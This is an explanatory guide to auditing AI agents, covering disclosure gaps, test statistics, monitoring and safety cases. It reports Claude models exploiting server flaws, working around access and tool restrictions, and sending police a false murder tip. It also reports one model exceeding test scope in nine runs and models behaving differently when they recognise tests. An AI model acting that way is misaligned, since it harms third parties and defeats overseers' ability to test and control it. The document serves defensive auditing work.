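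How much a review can correct this depends on its terms. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers had extensive other non-public data. They also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether their findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The retailer should ask for the same two disclosures when a vendor sends it a shortened audit report.

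### 1,350 questions asked from outside

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is in effect a large questionnaire filled in by outsiders. It records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents. The researchers used public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents. Seven of them filled in the fields, at least one other person reviewed each entry, and the developers had four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 23% of the companies replied, and the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

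The researchers found no information for 227 entries, or 17%, though the University of Cambridge's February 2026 press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives 198. Gaps were much more common in the eight safety fields, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty.

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
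| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, a document describing an AI system's safety and evaluations. According to the AI Agent Index website, these were the only four of the 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy to disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developers disclosed no internal safety results. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one.

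An empty field doesn't show that a control is missing. Staufer and colleagues use "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something didn't exist. They warn that they may have missed internal evaluations and documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. Shi and DiFranzo give a similar warning about their study of 63 public documents. Only two of those documents clearly described how to recover from a bad action, and only one clearly described how to challenge one.

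A developer's silence about safety testing may reveal little about whether it ran tests. Suppose 60 of 100 developers test their agents for safety and 15 of those publish the results. Of the 85 that publish nothing, 45 have run tests, so guessing that a silent developer hasn't tested would be wrong more often than right. If only 20 of the 100 had run tests and the same 15 published, the guess would be right for 80 of the 85. Public documents can't show which situation is closer to the truth.

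A filled field may be weak evidence too. HubSpot disclosed that an outside firm had tried to break into its Breeze agents as a security test, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methodology or results. A blank on a public index gives a buyer reason to ask the vendor for evidence, but not to reject the agent outright.

### The form that nobody had banned

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world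 impact.

A list of rules can miss a fault, as the case of the sensitive form shows. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal details, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a message in which it falsely claimed to recall seeing someone near the scene.

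An auditor who turned those instructions into a checklist would have had five sensible questions but no warning of the false tip. Adding "Can it send tips to the police?" now would prevent only a repeat of this case. It is safer to ask for a list of what the agent may submit and to which sites, and then have a component outside the model block everything else. That would have stopped the false tip even if nobody had foreseen it. It would also block useful actions that nobody listed, which would defeat the purpose of a test on random web pages. The retailer's agent does only a few kinds of work, so a list of permitted actions is practical there.

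Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first heard of the tip when Anthropic notified them on Wednesday 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Until a company detects an incident, it will truthfully tell an auditor that it knows of none, so an auditor who asks about incidents should also ask how the company would have found out about them.

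### Answers with an expiry date

In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from automated AI research were low for Anthropic's models as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review 16 weeks after that date. By then Anthropic might have been using newer models, and METR had reached no conclusion about those.

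Security arrangements also change, sometimes for the better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used to enable internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests but no longer does. In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. A questionnaire completed in September would be out of date on both points.

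The retailer can estimate how quickly its answers will go out of date. Its agent depends on eight components (a model, a harness and six plugins). If each changes on average once every three months, independently and at random, the retailer should expect 8/3 changes a month, and the chance of a month with none is e^(−8/3), or about 7%. Most of these changes will be harmless, but within a month the agent will probably differ slightly from the one an answer described. Each answer should therefore state its date and the versions it covers. The triggers for a new audit discussed earlier help only with changes the retailer notices.

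### Good controls, different behaviour

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran the test 43 times. In nine runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI reported no such action in the other 34.

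The test ran with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off, so the 21% does not show how often a released model would do this. Answers about the test's general setup, such as which safeguards were active and whether the internet was available, would have been the same for all 43 runs, but the model behaved differently from run to run. An auditor could have learned from those answers that a harmful action was possible, but not how often it would happen.

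Controls also tend to cover harmful actions more than poor decisions. The retailer's gateway can block an unapproved refund, but it has no rule against wrongly refusing one. The agent might, for example, reject more claims written in poor English while every permission, approval and log entry was in order. Someone has to compare its decisions on similar claims to find this out.

The reason METR's reviewers gave for thinking the risk low has a related weakness. If a system is safe mainly because its model isn't capable enough to do much harm, a more capable model could make the system dangerous while the organisation's answers about controls stay the same.

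### What 300 clean tests show

Behavioural tests address this limit directly, but it takes a surprising number of them to show that failures are rare. If an agent fails with probability p on each of n independent tests, the chance that it passes all of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. With 300 tests, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), which is 0.0099, or about 1%. In other words, an agent that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 tests about one time in 20. A quick approximation is 3/n. (The 1.2% given earlier for 300 memory searches is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% above it instead of 5%.)

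The retailer's agent makes 6,000 writes a month, so a failure rate of 1% would mean about 60 bad ones.

| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Bad writes a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 570 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 18,000 | 0.017% | 1 |

The figure of 60 is an upper limit. The agent may do much better, and its true failure rate could be zero. But a retailer that could tolerate only one bad write a month would need about 18,000 tests without a failure to show that the agent met that standard, which is as many writes as the agent makes in three months.

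Some behaviour is too rare for such tests to find reliably. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions. If the rate were 0.01% per test, 300 tests would have only a 3% chance of showing it.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and representative, and they seldom are. Writing 300 different tickets is tedious, so a tester might write 30 and make ten versions of each, with new names and amounts. If the agent handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the other nine too. If the correlation between versions is 0.5, each group of ten counts as about 1.8 independent tests under the formula used earlier for auditing agents, and all 300 count as about 55. The highest failure rate compatible with the results then rises from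 1% to 5.3%, or about 320 bad writes a month.

One set of Anthropic's tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 had two problems. According to the system card, quoted by Willison, the tests were many similar variants of three core scenarios, and the model often stated that it was being tested. Because of these statements, Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations and chose not to report them in full. Good results are less reassuring if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that this behaviour is more common than the company believes.

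Invented tickets can also leave out the difficult cases. Suppose 2% of the retailer's 6,000 monthly writes involve two customers at the same address, and the agent gets a quarter of these wrong. It would make 30 bad writes a month, and 300 invented tickets that each involve only one customer would not reveal any of these errors.

The retailer can avoid some of these problems by having a person check 300 of last month's real writes, chosen at random. The sample is representative of that month, and the agent did not make those writes for a test. But any errors have already reached customers, and next month's tickets may differ.

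The retailer doesn't need this arithmetic for a fixed rule, such as denying a database account permission to delete rows. It should rely on such rules where a mistake would be serious, and keep statistical testing for behaviour that no rule can control.

### Do good answers predict fewer incidents?

There is little evidence that security questionnaires predict breaches or insurance claims, and hardly any for AI agents. Bousetouane's index, described earlier, predicted failures in his company's own test scenarios, not incidents in live systems. Shi and DiFranzo say that their questions do not predict incidents.

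An insurer would be well placed to study whether companies that report having a control make fewer claims, because it has applicants' answers and their later claims. If 5% of companies without the control made a claim each year and the control halved that rate, a one-year study would need about 900 companies with the control and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

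Even a large study could mislead. Large online retailers may have better controls than small shops but also attract more attacks, so a simple comparison could link good answers with more claims. A company with good logs will also discover incidents that others miss. The insurer may have no claims data for the applicants with the worst answers because it turned them away. Researchers could avoid these problems with random assignment, as in the Gujarat experiment. They could audit the agents of a random half of an insurer's customers and count incidents in both halves using the same detection method.

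Until someone does this, the retailer shouldn't read its score as a probability. Passing 19 of 20 questions doesn't mean the agent has a 5% chance of causing an incident.

### Why ask at all?

A bad answer is usually more reliable than a good one, because people have reasons to overstate their controls but few reasons to invent a weakness. The auditor has quickly found a problem if nobody can name the owner of a credential that can change the whole database, if the list of plugins is incomplete, or if nobody has ever restored a backup.

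Behavioural tests are a poor way to find faults such as empty backups or having nobody responsible for the agent. An agent could pass 18,000 tests with both faults, because neither affects a run in which nothing goes wrong.

In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues identified, without running any tests, four agents that could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. The developers may have an undocumented way to stop them. But a customer who urgently needs to stop an agent can't use a control that isn't documented, so here the missing documentation is itself a fault.

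This defence covers facts that are easy to state and hard to fake, such as a name, a list or the date of a restoration, but not questions like "Is the agent reliable?"

### What other methods add

A checklist becomes more useful alongside methods that cover what it misses.

| Method | What it adds to a checklist | What it still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | A reasoned argument that the controls together are enough | Show that its assumptions are true |
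| Continuous monitoring | Evidence about the current system and its real work | Catch behaviour the monitor doesn't recognise |
| Incident reporting | Faults that nobody thought to ask about | Prevent the first case, or count cases nobody detected |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report has a similar structure, with eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that Anthropic has considered the right threats. Checklists seldom cover that last claim, although every other answer depends on it.

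Setting out the argument lets a reviewer challenge a single step. Jurkovic and colleagues could accept Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it, which a list of passes and failures would not have allowed. Anthropic published an earlier example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with an internal review and an independent one by METR. But a long argument can be persuasive without being right, and few people will check it. The August report is 186 pages long. Two pages would probably be enough for the retailer, and the most valuable part would be the list of assumptions, such as "the payment service is the only way to pay a refund".

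Continuous monitoring covers the time between audits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Separate monitors read the transcripts of recent tests and found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to outside systems being compromised. A questionnaire would probably have missed these, since a misconfiguration is something its owner didn't intend.

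Monitoring works best when faults are fairly common. A monitor that catches 80% of the retailer's bad writes and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones would raise about 107 alerts in a month with 60 bad writes, and 48 of those alerts would be real. In a month with six bad writes, it would raise about 65 alerts, and only about five would be real. Staff who find 12 false alarms for each real one may stop checking alerts carefully. The retailer also needs to test the monitor with planted errors, as it does its reviewers.

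Incident reporting lets organisations learn from faults found elsewhere. After October's report, any company whose agent browses the web could ask whether that agent can submit forms on other people's sites. But a count of reported incidents is a poor measure of safety. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or security concerns for eight of the 30 agents, including some from the companies that disclose most. Researchers may have examined those products more closely, or the developers may have been more willing to report problems.

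The retailer can make incident reports more useful by setting a deadline for them in its contracts. A vendor might have to report any unintended action on the retailer's systems within three days of discovering it, and state how long the action went unnoticed. The retailer should promise its own customers the same. After each report, somebody has to decide whether the checklist needs a new question, and the auditor can check this by picking three incidents from the past year and asking what changed.
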